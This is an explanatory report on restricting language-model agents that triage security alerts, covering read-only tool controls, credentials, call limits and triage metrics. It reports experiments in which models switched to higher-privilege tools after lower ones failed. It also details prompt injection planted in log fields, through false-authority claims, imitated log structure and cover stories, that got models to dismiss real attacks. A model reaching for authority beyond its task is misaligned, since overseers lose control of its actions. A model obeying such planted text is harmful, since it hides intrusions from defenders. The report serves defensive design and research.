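# Tool restrictions and call limits for language model agents that triage security alerts

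## What does a language model do when it triages a security alert?

Security alert triage is the first decision on a warning from an organisation's monitoring systems. The decision-maker either dismisses the alert, which closes it with no further review, or escalates it to a human analyst. Researchers and vendors now also give this decision to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing searches of the organisation's logs and reading the results before it answers. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents of all kinds and concluded that the field has agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Setting bounds for a triage agent means making fairly ordinary engineering decisions about which tools it may use, how many times it may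 use them, which alerts fixed code should handle instead, and what to do when the monitoring data is incomplete.

### Alerts and the people who read them

An alert is a record that a detection rule produces when some activity may be an attack. Some rules are so broad that they fire on every successful login to a mail server. Rules run over telemetry, which is the logs, metrics, traces and events that monitoring tools collect. A security information and event management system (SIEM) stores the security logs, makes them searchable and raises alerts.

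The people who handle the alerts work in a security operations centre, or SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied one from the inside, the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It monitors a network with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users. Its analysts use a SIEM dashboard that combines network monitoring, system logs, audit records and outside lists of suspicious addresses.

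In a typical SOC, junior (tier-1) analysts look at an alert first and escalate it to tiers 2 and 3 when they cannot rule out an attack. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) reports that they use four kinds of information: whether the alert is relevant to the organisation, which other alerts surround it, what the affected machine has been doing, and whether there is evidence that an attack took place or succeeded. Much of this know-how is tacit and differs between analysts. In a controlled experiment with ten tier-1 analysts and 200 alerts, the same team found that analysts who followed a written four-stage process were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment than those who did not. The sample is small, but an agent's errors should be compared with those of human analysts, who also make many.

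Most alerts are harmless. Over four years, the Illinois SOC's network monitoring tool raised about 115.6 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and Yang and colleagues could associate only 0.01% of them with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched its pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For instance, a rule that flags an outdated version of Java will keep firing at an organisation that deliberately keeps that version for an old system. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports that practitioners also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. The Illinois percentages cover only network alerts from one research network that is partly open to outside connections by design, so other SOCs will see a different mix.

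Triage requires investigation because of benign triggers, in which harmless activity looks exactly like what the rule was written to detect. Only local context can show that the activity is harmless. Collecting that context takes time, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) notes that overwhelmed analysts often manage to investigate only a limited number of alerts.

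An analyst who is wrongly passed a benign alert loses some time but finds out that it was benign. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a dismissed attack may get no further review. Nobody then learns that the dismissal was wrong. Attacks often set off more than one rule. When an attacker took over a database server at the Illinois centre in November 2021 and used it to try logins on other machines, those attempts alone raised 1,069 alerts, and one wrong dismissal would hardly have hidden them. But an agent that misreads one of those alerts may well misread the rest in the same way. And the network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert data.

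### One alert, step by step

Nie and colleagues describe an agent's work as a cycle in which it observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons about the result. An ordinary program runs this cycle by calling a language model repeatedly. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps. The program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a request to use one of the tools. The program runs the code behind that tool, then sends the output back to the model, and the model either gives its final answer or requests more calls. The model has no connection of its own to the SIEM. The program runs or refuses each request, and most restrictions on triage agents depend on this division of labour.

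One alert in a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built from recorded company telemetry records a user's successful login to a mail server from an address inside the company network. The alert has a severity of 3 out of 15 and is benign. The facts below come from the benchmark, but the order of the searches is an illustration.

The program receives each alert before the language model does. The designer can have fixed code handle some alerts without the model, which is called running in deterministic mode. For example, the code could close every alert about a successful mail login from an internal address. The rule that flags these logins produced 433 alerts in the benchmark's main sample, all of them benign. But a thief with a stolen password also logs in successfully, so the code could close an alert about a real attack.

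If the program passes the alert to a model, it also sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Tsegai and colleagues offered four search operations and a lookup of host names. The searches could fetch related alerts by rule, machine and time; follow a user name or address through the security records; count alerts over a period; and pick out spikes and rare combinations. None of the tools could lock an account or disconnect a machine, so a designer who wanted those actions would have to add them. A designer who does not want them should make sure that the program refuses any request for a tool outside the list, because the list works as an allow-list only if the program enforces it.

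Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a language model. The agent's program requests a list of tools from an MCP server, the program that offers them, then sends each call as a message with the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that the company handed the standard over to a fund under the Linux Foundation a year after introducing it. By the company's own count, there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at the time.

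For the mail login, the model might first request all security records about this user in the minutes around the alert. The program checks the arguments and runs the search under a credential, which is an account or token that the SIEM accepts. The choice of credential is separate from the choice of tools. A search tool that runs under an administrator's token has the administrator's permissions, so a flaw in the tool's code could expose far more than searching. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to depend on the credentials sent with the request, so two agents can get different lists from the same server. It also requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls.

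The search returns seven successful logins in three minutes, all from the same internal address. The program adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again. (Log entries can contain text that an attacker planted to change what the model does, which is called prompt injection.) Seven logins in three minutes is odd enough to investigate further. The model might next search for failed logins to the same account, which would suggest that someone was guessing the password, and then for logins from outside the network. Neither search finds any records. A mail program that keeps reconnecting would explain the logins, and nothing the model has found points to an attack, so it dismisses the alert.

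The triage could easily have ended differently. In the trace that Tsegai and colleagues print, the investigating agent looked at the same seven logins, took their tight timing as a sign of a script, and proposed to escalate with a stated confidence of 0.95. A second agent objected that repeated logins from one internal address fit a reconnecting mail client, and a third agent dismissed the alert. More searching might not have settled the disagreement, because the first two agents already had the same records and disagreed about what they meant.

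The designer also has to decide how long the loop may run. OpenAI's guide lets a program continue for as many tool calls as the task requires, so any limit has to come from the designer, as a call budget that the program enforces. The program has to count calls rather than turns of the loop, because a model may request several calls in one turn. Counting is easier in the agent's own program, which can link each call to an investigation, than in an MCP server. In the revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July, the protocol has no session linking one request to the next, so a server has no built-in way to identify ten searches as part of one investigation.

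Finally, a designer can affect which logs reach the SIEM, although this happens outside the loop. The search for failed logins ran correctly and found no records. That is reassuring only if the mail server sends its failed logins to the SIEM. If it sends only successful logins, or stopped sending anything an hour ago, the same search will also find nothing. MCP can flag a failed tool call so that the model can try again, but a search through missing data does not fail. Activity that the available telemetry or alert rules cannot show is called a blind spot, and from inside the loop the model may be unable to tell a blind spot from a quiet network.

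Designers also differ in how much of the investigation they let the model direct. Eilertsen and colleagues always start with the same overview query, which counts events and lists the most frequent alert types and addresses. A model then picks from four prepared queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. A new call to the model summarises the results, and another returns one of four outcomes: malicious, benign, uncertain, or a need for more evidence. The last outcome starts another round of investigation, up to a limit of two rounds in total. In their experiment, this workflow gave significantly more accurate verdicts than the same models without it. However, the test was narrow, using a single made-up alert ("Suspicious behaviour") and two half-hour stretches of logs, only one of which contained an attack.

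### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an agent triages 1,000 alerts, of which attacks caused 20. The counts are invented.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 48 | 932 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attack alerts that the agent escalated, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The missed-attack rate is the share of attack alerts that it did not escalate, here 4 of 20, or 20%, so it always equals 100% minus recall. The research literature usually calls this the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that came from attacks, here 16 of 64, or 25%.

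Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is (16 + 932) / 1,000, or 94.8%. A program that dismisses every alert would get all 980 benign alerts right and all 20 attack alerts wrong, for an accuracy of 98%. It would score higher than the agent despite catching no attacks, and its lead would grow as attacks became rarer. If attacks caused 0.01% of alerts, the program would score 99.99%. The share of alerts sent to analysts can mislead in the same way. As Tsegai and colleagues observe, a system that dismisses every alert creates no work for analysts and misses every attack.

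Precision has a different weakness because it depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the invented agent worked in a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks, and still escalated 80% of attack alerts and about 4.9% of benign ones, analysts would receive 8 attack alerts and roughly 4,900 benign ones a day. Precision would fall from 25% to less than 0.2%, while recall would stay at 80% as long as the attacks were of the same kind.

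Published test sets tend to contain a much larger share of attack alerts than a SOC sees. In the main sample of Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of 1,247 alerts came from attacks, about 18%, so a program that dismissed everything would be 82% accurate. Part of the gap between this 18% and the 0.01% in Illinois comes from different definitions. Almost all of the 225 alerts came from scans of a web server, which the benchmark counts as attacks, whereas the 0.01% covers only alerts that Yang and colleagues could associate with a successful break-in. The missed-attack rate also counts alerts rather than attacks, so if one intrusion raises 200 alerts and the agent escalates only one, the rate is 99.5% even though an analyst has been told about the intrusion.

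### Triage and outage diagnosis

Engineers who keep online services running also use agents to search logs, metrics and traces when they get an alert. When a shop's payment page stops working, the engineers already know something is wrong, and the agent's job is to find the cause. A triage agent starts from an alert that most likely means nothing and has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. Unlike a broken service, an attacker may delete logs or make malicious activity look routine. If an agent names the wrong cause for an outage, someone keeps looking because the page is still down, but after a triage agent wrongly dismisses an alert, nobody may be looking.

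Some findings about outage diagnosis should also apply to alert triage, such as how an agent behaves when it runs out of calls or when a tool returns nothing. But an agent's score for finding the cause of an outage cannot be used to estimate how often it misses attacks. This report labels evidence from outage diagnosis wherever it appears below.

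## How can an agent be held to reading only?

A read-only agent can retrieve data but cannot change the systems under investigation. Designers try to enforce this at several points between the model's request and the system that would carry it out. They use an instruction in the prompt, a filter on the tools the model receives, a check on each command, and a credential that cannot write, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. They also limit which data the agent can reach, though this restricts reading, not writing. The OWASP Foundation, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "excessive agency" in its list for language model applications. It traces the problem to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and too little human approval.

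Suppose the SOC of an online shop gives its agent a log search, a tool for Kubernetes commands and access to a cloud account. Kubernetes runs software in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and engineers control it with a command-line program, `kubectl`. Containers run inside units called pods, and each pod belongs to a namespace, a named section of the cluster. An alert reports that the pod `checkout` in the namespace `payments` has connected to an unfamiliar address. To triage the alert, the agent has to read the pod's logs and find out who recently changed the pod, but it doesn't have to change anything itself.

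### Asking the model not to write

The easiest restriction to add is a line in the prompt such as "use only read operations". It will stop some needless writes by a model that follows its instructions. Tetrate's *Agent Security* argues that it gives almost no protection against prompt injection, a confused model or a software bug. Tetrate has an interest in this argument because it sells a gateway that enforces rules outside the model, but some experimental evidence also supports it.

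*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but failures affected even these models. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 35 after trying two of the lower-privilege tools.

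Infrastructure tasks, which include security operations, produced some of the highest rates, at 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. The team then instructed three small Qwen models to prefer minimal privileges and to retry before moving to a stronger tool. This lowered the rate, but it helped less once tools had started to fail. No attacker took part in these tests, and newer models may do better. Still, log searches do time out, and an agent might then reach for a stronger tool, as many of these models did.

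Whoever maintains the prompt has to retest it each time the model changes, because the same words can have a different effect on a new model.

### Choosing which tools the model receives

A filter removes tools from the list before the model gets it. The shop's Kubernetes server might offer tools that restart pods or run commands inside them, but the agent's program would pass on only a tool for reading. The program still has to refuse calls to the removed tools, because the model might guess a tool's name or take it from text an attacker has planted. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) makes this refusal an explicit condition of its method, which hides risky tools until the program has trusted evidence that someone authorised their use.

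The filter can also run outside the agent's code. A revision of the Model Context Protocol announced in July puts the tool's name in a header of the HTTP request, so a gateway between the agent and the server can refuse a call without parsing the message. The server then has to check that the header and the message name the same tool. Otherwise, an attacker could get a forbidden call past the gateway by putting a harmless tool's name in the header.

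Some servers have a read-only setting, but the defaults differ. AWS's hosted server for its Kubernetes service (EKS) has a `--read-only` flag that limits it to read-only tools. Cloud Native Now's *Self-Healing Kubernetes Gets Real—and Risky* describes AWS's EKS server as read-only by default, with an `--allow-write` flag for changes. An engineer who expects the read-only default but installs a version that needs the `--read-only` flag could leave write access on.

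A filter on tools doesn't limit what a permitted tool can do. The protocol's specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, whose main argument is a database query. A filter that allows this tool allows every query the database will accept. The team running the agent also has to review the filter's list whenever a server adds or changes a tool. An allow-list makes this easier because a new tool stays blocked until someone adds it.

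### Labels from the tool's author

Someone has to decide which tools only read. MCP lets a server attach annotations to each tool. One of these, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool that does not modify its environment. It defaults to false, and a related annotation, `destructiveHint`, defaults to true, so a client that follows the defaults treats an unannotated tool as possibly destructive.

The server's author sets these labels. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's developer documentation, *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a server can be labeled read-only and still delete files, and recommended network controls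 or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust.

The label has some use when the same organisation runs both the agent and the server. A program can then approve tools labelled read-only automatically and ask a person about the rest. But an honest author can also mislabel a tool, or later add an option that lets it write data and forget to change the label. For servers run by other organisations, the SOC should classify each tool itself.

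### Reads that do more than read

Classifying tools is hard because many systems do not clearly separate reading from writing. In a general command shell, `find` lists files, but `find -delete` removes them. Most `SELECT` statements in a PostgreSQL database only return rows, but `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(...)` disconnects another user. Splunk, a widely used SIEM, has search commands that write results to a table (`outputlookup`) or hide events from later searches (`delete`). An agent given only a log search might therefore be able to hide evidence, although `delete` requires a special permission.

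Some reads have side effects by design. When a program receives a message from Amazon's queue service, the service temporarily hides that message from other programs, so an agent that inspects a payment queue could delay a payment. Reading a stored password changes nothing, but the agent may then be able to use that password to write to another system.

Other reads simply use a lot of computing resources. A search over a year of logs can slow the SIEM for the analysts who are using it. Zhao's *What safety boundary should an AI incident investigation tool have?* describes how Open Investigator, an open-source tool that he maintains, handles this problem on individual machines. The tool runs light checks of Java programs by default but requires separate approval for a heap dump, which copies a program's memory to a file. A heap dump counts as a read under a narrow definition, but it can pause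 the program, and the file may contain customers' data.

### Checking each command and its arguments

A check on commands can draw the line where a list of tool names cannot. For the shop, the allow-list might look like this:

| Tool | Permitted operations | Limits on each request |
|---|---|---|
| `search_logs` | Searches of the cluster's audit log and the payment application's log | 24 hours of data, 500 results, 30 seconds |
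| `kubectl_read` | `get` for pods, services and events; `logs` for pods | `payments` namespace, 500 lines, no continuous output |
| `cloud_read` | `cloudtrail lookup-events`, `ec2 describe-instances`, `ec2 describe-security-groups` | One account, one region, 100 results |

CloudTrail is Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account, and EC2 is its service for renting virtual machines.

The program has to split each command into its parts and compare every part with the list. It should then run `kubectl` directly with those arguments instead of handing the text to a shell. Otherwise the model could request `kubectl logs checkout; kubectl delete pod checkout`, which starts with a permitted command and then deletes the pod. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a check of this kind for training. A broker between the model and its tools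 parses each proposed action and calculates by fixed rules how much authority it would use. The training then rewards models for completing the task with authority that fits it. This training may reduce bad requests, but a SOC would still need the program to refuse the ones that remain.

Some designers list forbidden commands instead. Tetrate reports that its agent for cloud costs checks each command for words such as `create`, `delete`, `terminate`, `put` and `remove` before running it. The company calls this list incomplete by definition. For example, `aws s3 rm` deletes stored files but contains none of the published words. A word filter can also block harmless requests. A careless pattern for `start` would refuse `--start-time`, an option that many metric searches need. Tetrate also filters the characters in each argument and runs the commands in a temporary container with read-only credentials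 and a 180-second time limit, so a gap in the word list need not lead to a deletion.

An allow-list fails more safely, but it needs engineers who know each command language well and keep up with new versions. Fixed functions reduce that work and leave less to check, but the model cannot run a search that nobody anticipated. Zhao describes a safe mode in Open Investigator in which the model can call functions such as `oi_auth_check` and `oi_net_snap` but cannot write operating-system commands. A second mode accepts commands, with a read-only filter and a log.

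### Credentials that cannot write

A credential without write permissions moves the decision to the system that holds the data. If the shop's program makes a mistake in its command check, the Kubernetes cluster can still refuse. A role that matches the allow-list would be:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: triage-reader
  namespace: payments
rules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
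    resources: ["pods", "services", "events"]
    verbs: ["get", "list"]
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["pods/log"]
    verbs: ["get"]
```

An administrator attaches this role to a service account (an identity for a program), and the agent's tool uses that account. The cluster rejects any request that no role permits, so the agent cannot delete a pod, run a command inside one or read stored secrets. In the cloud account, the matching role would grant `cloudtrail:LookupEvents`, `ec2:DescribeInstances` and `ec2:DescribeSecurityGroups`. The SIEM account would permit searches of the two logs but not search commands that write data.

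AWS's *Architecting conversational observability for cloud applications* describes a working read-only design for outage diagnosis rather than alert triage. A chatbot passes the model's `kubectl` commands to an assistant inside the cluster. The assistant runs only read-only commands from an allow-list, under a service account with read-only permissions. AWS advises limiting that account to pods, services, events and logs in specific namespaces, and removing sensitive information from application logs before the system processes them. The post is AWS's own guide to building the system and reports no measurements of attacks or lost accuracy.

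Tetrate's argument for this layer is that its cost agent cannot terminate virtual machines, whatever the model decides, because the agent's role doesn't include that permission. The argument holds for the agent's own credential, but it fails if the tool's server also stores an administrator's token, or if a log line contains a working password that another tool can use. Kubernetes permissions accumulate, so a second role on the same service account can also add write access.

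Broad patterns cause a similar problem. Tetrate's published list includes `ec2:Describe*`, which covers every EC2 operation whose name begins with "Describe". One of them can return a machine's start-up script, which may contain passwords. Each system's administrators have to review the roles, often in more than one place. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, has users set up both cloud policies and Kubernetes permissions to connect an agent to EKS, and a mistake in either can undo the other. Administrators can test the result by running `kubectl auth can-i` to check, without deleting anything, whether the service account may delete a pod.

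Any triage system still has to make one write, because dismissing an alert changes its status. The program can make that change itself, under a separate credential, after the model answers, so the model needs no tool for it.

### Limiting what the agent can read

A read-only credential may still be able to read all of the company's data. The shop's role applies only to the `payments` namespace, so a manipulated agent cannot collect logs from the human resources system. The next section covers what an attacker can still do through permitted reads.

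Tetrate separates cloud accounts with a chain of roles. The agent's long-lived credential only lets it take on an organisation-wide role. From that role, the agent can take on a read-only role in each account, using temporary credentials that expire after an hour. An administrator can cut the agent off from one account by changing that account's policy. A thief who stole the long-lived credential would have no direct access to any account, and would also need a separate identifier to use the organisation-wide role.

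Time limits and result limits mostly need code in the tool or settings in the SIEM, since an ordinary Kubernetes role cannot restrict access to "the last 24 hours". The data owners and the people who run the SIEM have to maintain these limits together and make them wide enough for the investigation. If the attacker entered through the shop's `web` namespace eight days ago, a day of logs from `payments` will not show it, and the agent may dismiss the alert. Neither Tetrate nor AWS reports how often such limits hide evidence.

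### One request at each layer

The permitted request in this table is for the last hour of logs from the `checkout` pod. The refused requests differ because each layer catches something that earlier layers could let through.

| Layer | Last hour of `checkout` logs | A request that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model requests the logs as part of its investigation. | Text in a log tells the model to delete the pod, and the model declines. No code enforces this. |
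| Tool list | `kubectl_read` is on the list. | The model requests `kubectl_delete`. The program refuses the unknown tool. |
| Command check | `logs`, the namespace and the line limit match the allow-list. | The model requests `kubectl exec checkout -- sh`, which opens a shell in the pod. The program refuses `exec`. |
| Credential | The role grants `get` on `pods/log`. | A bug in the command check lets `kubectl get secrets` through. The cluster refuses it. |
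| Data limits | One hour and 500 lines are within the limits. | The model requests 90 days of audit logs. The credential can read them, but the search tool refuses the range. |

The program has to tell the model that it refused the request. If it returns an empty result instead, the model may conclude that the logs contain nothing suspicious. Model Context Protocol recommends passing error messages on to the model, and such a message would let the model ask for one day of logs instead of 90. In the experiment by Yang, Bu and colleagues, errors also led models to try more powerful tools, but here the model has none.

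### Different tools for different agents

A SOC can also divide tools among several agents. A triage agent might search alerts and check whether a file is known to be malicious, while only a response agent has tools to run commands on laptops and servers or disconnect them from the network. Planted text in an alert could still mislead the triage agent, but that agent couldn't run anything on those machines. The separation weakens if the response agent acts on whatever the triage agent writes, because the triage agent's summary can include the planted text.

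GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature of the software development platform. The feature sorts tools by what they do. Read tools retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools remove them. Administrators can let each tool run silently, require a user's approval, or deny it, which removes it from the agent's list. The rules depend on the user's role. A project can make its group's rules stricter but not looser.

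GitLab's table of defaults allows reads and requires approval for writes and deletes, but the same page states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". An administrator who wants a tool blocked should therefore set the rule explicitly. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools.

It is unclear whether dividing tools makes triage more accurate. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built a triage system in which one agent chooses a workflow for the alert, others gather evidence and another gives the verdict. They compared it with a single agent on recorded SOC investigations. On alerts that needed escalation, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for the divided system and 0.66 for the single agent. They also report a lower false positive rate, 14.2% compared with 24.9%, but the errors they count are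 alerts that the system wrongly labelled as needing no action, which would normally count as misses.

The experiment cannot show what dividing the tools contributed. Wei and colleagues state that all of their agents shared the single agent's tool library, although their written workflows each name only the tools they use. For example, the workflow for a new user account names only a lookup of user records. The multi-agent system also had specialised instructions, made more than twice as many tool calls as the single agent and used almost six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Any of these could explain the improvement. Isolating the effect of dividing the tools would require running the same agents twice, once with separate tools and once with all of them. The library also includes a tool that writes an incident's status, so sharing all of it gives every agent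 a way to write.

### Stopped attacks and lost tasks

A useful test of a restriction has to measure how much work the agent still completes as well as how many attacks fail, because blocking every tool call would stop every attack that depends on one. Several recent tests use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection during tasks such as banking. It measures the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. These tests are controlled experiments, but none of their tasks is alert triage.

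*Progent* (2025) applies rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. A language model generates some of the rules for each task and updates them as the task proceeds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares a newer system with a version of Progent that used hand-written rules, running both on the same model, twice per set of tasks. No attack succeeded against either. During attacks, the agent using Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for the newer system. This suggests that the two systems reduce task completion by about the same amount, but these figures alone don't show how many tasks an unrestricted agent would have completed.

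*aiAuthZ* (2026) put a gateway with a strict allow-list in front of two current models and tested them on 20 pairs of a banking task and an attack. When there was no attack, the gateway lowered the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% on both models. The whole drop came from blocking one legitimate first payment to a new recipient, so the test is too small to give a reliable rate. Neither model fell for the attack even without the gateway, so the gateway did not reduce attack success on this test, though it did stop seven calls that the models made in the attacker's direction.

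Attacks succeeded far more often in other tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attack cases on each of four models. In an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls, attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 90% of the time. Making the agent plan its steps first reduced the rate for three of the four models, by 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but probably makes the agent less flexible when something unexpected happens. The gap between these rates and the zero in *aiAuthZ* probably reflects different models as well as different attacks. A SOC therefore has to measure how often attacks succeed against its own agent before it can know what a restriction adds.

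Iyer and Babu report the most favourable result. On their own benchmark, hiding risky tools until their use was authorised eliminated injected calls to those tools, and agents still completed the tasks that required them. They repeated the test with seven hosted models and found the same pattern. The protection failed when planted text could forge the authorisation, and the method does not prevent calls with bad arguments or misuse of low-risk tools.

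That exclusion matters for triage, where nearly all of the tools are low-risk searches. *Progent* likewise permits non-sensitive read-only tools throughout its AgentDojo tests. The experiments mostly measure whether a restriction stops payments, messages and deletions, which a read-only triage agent has no tools to perform. Work lost to a restriction can also be harder to notice in triage. A person trying to make a payment will notice that it was blocked, but a triage agent that cannot run a search may still confidently dismiss the alert.

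## What can still go wrong when every tool is read-only?

An agent with only read-only tools cannot delete a pod or lock an account, even if an attacker gets it to try. But a program or a person acts on the agent's answer, so an attacker who can influence that answer might get a real attack dismissed, extract sensitive data from the company's logs, or lead an analyst to carry out a harmful fix.

### How an attacker's text reaches the agent

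Logs store much of what outsiders send to a system. If someone tries to log in to the online shop under a user name that doesn't exist, the shop may log the name exactly as typed. Web servers commonly log the requested address and the user agent, a line that identifies the browser but that the sender can change to anything. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) also lists the names of files in cloud storage and the parameters of requests to a cloud provider. It argues that providers are right to record these faithfully, and that designers should therefore treat the log as untrusted input.

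An attacker can try to mislead the agent without access to the SIEM. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The SOC collects the request anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an agent to visit a planted web page.

Failed requests are an especially good way for an attacker to get text into logs, since developers tend to log errors in detail. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built a tool that explores an application's public pages and sends malformed requests with chosen text in the fields it can change. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing that text.

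Outsiders can write only some fields. The system supplies the time and the error code, and an attacker has limited influence over the network address. In a hotel booking application that Pasquini and colleagues also attacked, the planted text could reach only the recorded web addresses, where the standard encoding of special characters garbled it. A defender who knows the application can therefore list the fields that outsiders can write, and some defences depend on such a list.

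### When a verdict closes an alert

Suppose a triage program closes an alert whenever the first line of the model's answer says "false positive, high confidence". (An Elastic workflow covered later also parses a verdict line.) The model has no `close_alert` tool and its search credential cannot change an alert, but it can still close the alert by writing that line. An attacker can do the same by planting text that gets the model to write it. Because the verdict can close an alert, a designer should list it among the agent's permissions.

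Tsegai and colleagues tell their judging model that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert and that a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary escalation. The model should dismiss an alert only if evidence explains the activity as benign or the alert shows no sign of an attack. It should reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. These instructions are sensible, but the prompt doesn't enforce them, and an attacker can supply the benign explanation.

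### How often planted text changes the verdict

Pandey and Bhujang ran a controlled experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They gave it computer-generated security logs but no tools, and asked for a verdict on each record, a summary or a recommended response. For every combination of attack, defence and task, they planted text in 120 malicious records and left 80 benign ones unchanged.

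Neither plain commands to disregard earlier instructions nor commands disguised as encoded data ever produced a benign verdict. Two other attacks did better, one that falsely claimed to come from someone with authority in the SOC and one that imitated the log's structure so that the planted text looked like an official conclusion. The table gives the share of malicious records on which each succeeded, and the average over all four attacks and three tasks.

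| Defence | False authority, verdicts | Imitated structure, summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Tags marking fields as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags and a fixed output format | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Tagging the data as untrusted helped a lot against false authority, but much less against imitated structure. Adding a fixed output format lowered the average attack success rate, but false authority succeeded more often with the format than with tags alone (33% compared with 15%, well beyond the margin of error of 7 to 9 points). A fixed format keeps stray text out of the output, but the model still reads the planted text before it chooses a label.

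With no defence, imitated structure never made the model write an explicit benign label, but in 96% of cases the summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A program that scanned the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

These percentages come from one old model, and the attacker had only one try at each record. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models against an attacker who could try again. The experiment used a simulated company with labelled attacks. A model received each alert with up to 25 events and background on the users and machines involved, and was told to treat every field as untrusted data. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

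Fixed strings of instructions again had almost no effect, leading Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to dismiss one attack and Gemini 4 to dismiss none. The persistent attacker was another language model, which wrote text for fields that an intruder could legitimately fill in, saw the verdict and revised the text. Without any planted text, flash-lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22% dismissed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Three more attempts got no more dismissed.

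The texts that worked were cover stories that gave the activity an ordinary business reason, such as maintenance that another team had approved. Telling the model to treat fields as data offers little protection, because it can treat a cover story as data and still believe it. Analysts use such explanations to recognise benign triggers, so a model that ignored them all would escalate far too many alerts.

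Canale's attacker saw every verdict, which a real intruder may not be able to do. An intruder would then have to guess the verdicts from whether anyone blocked the account, but could also practice against a copy of the same commercial model.

### Letting code limit the verdict

A program can accept or overrule the model's verdict. Mandal's *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails* describes one such system, which the security company Aurva runs in production. The model chooses one of seven labels, and code checks whether the evidence has the structure the label requires. For example, the code rejects "malicious intent" unless the answer includes a sequence of events over time or at least one signal typical of an attacker. The later step that writes the explanation cannot change an accepted label.

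Mandal states that these checks do not prevent prompt injection. An attacker who influences the model can still affect which of the permitted labels it chooses. The system's strictest checks apply to the most alarming labels, which protects analysts from false alarms, but an attacker wants a real attack to be missed. An early step in the same system lets the model mark a group of signals for suppression, which drops the group as noise. The account is the company's own and deliberately gives no accuracy figures.

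In triage, the model should have to give evidence when it labels an alert benign. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring it to cite specific fields for any benign judgment. This is useful only if the program also has a record of who can write to those fields. For instance, if the model cites a maintenance ticket number in a command line, the program could look the ticket up in the company's own ticketing system. A number the attacker invented would probably fail this check, but a real number copied from elsewhere could pass.

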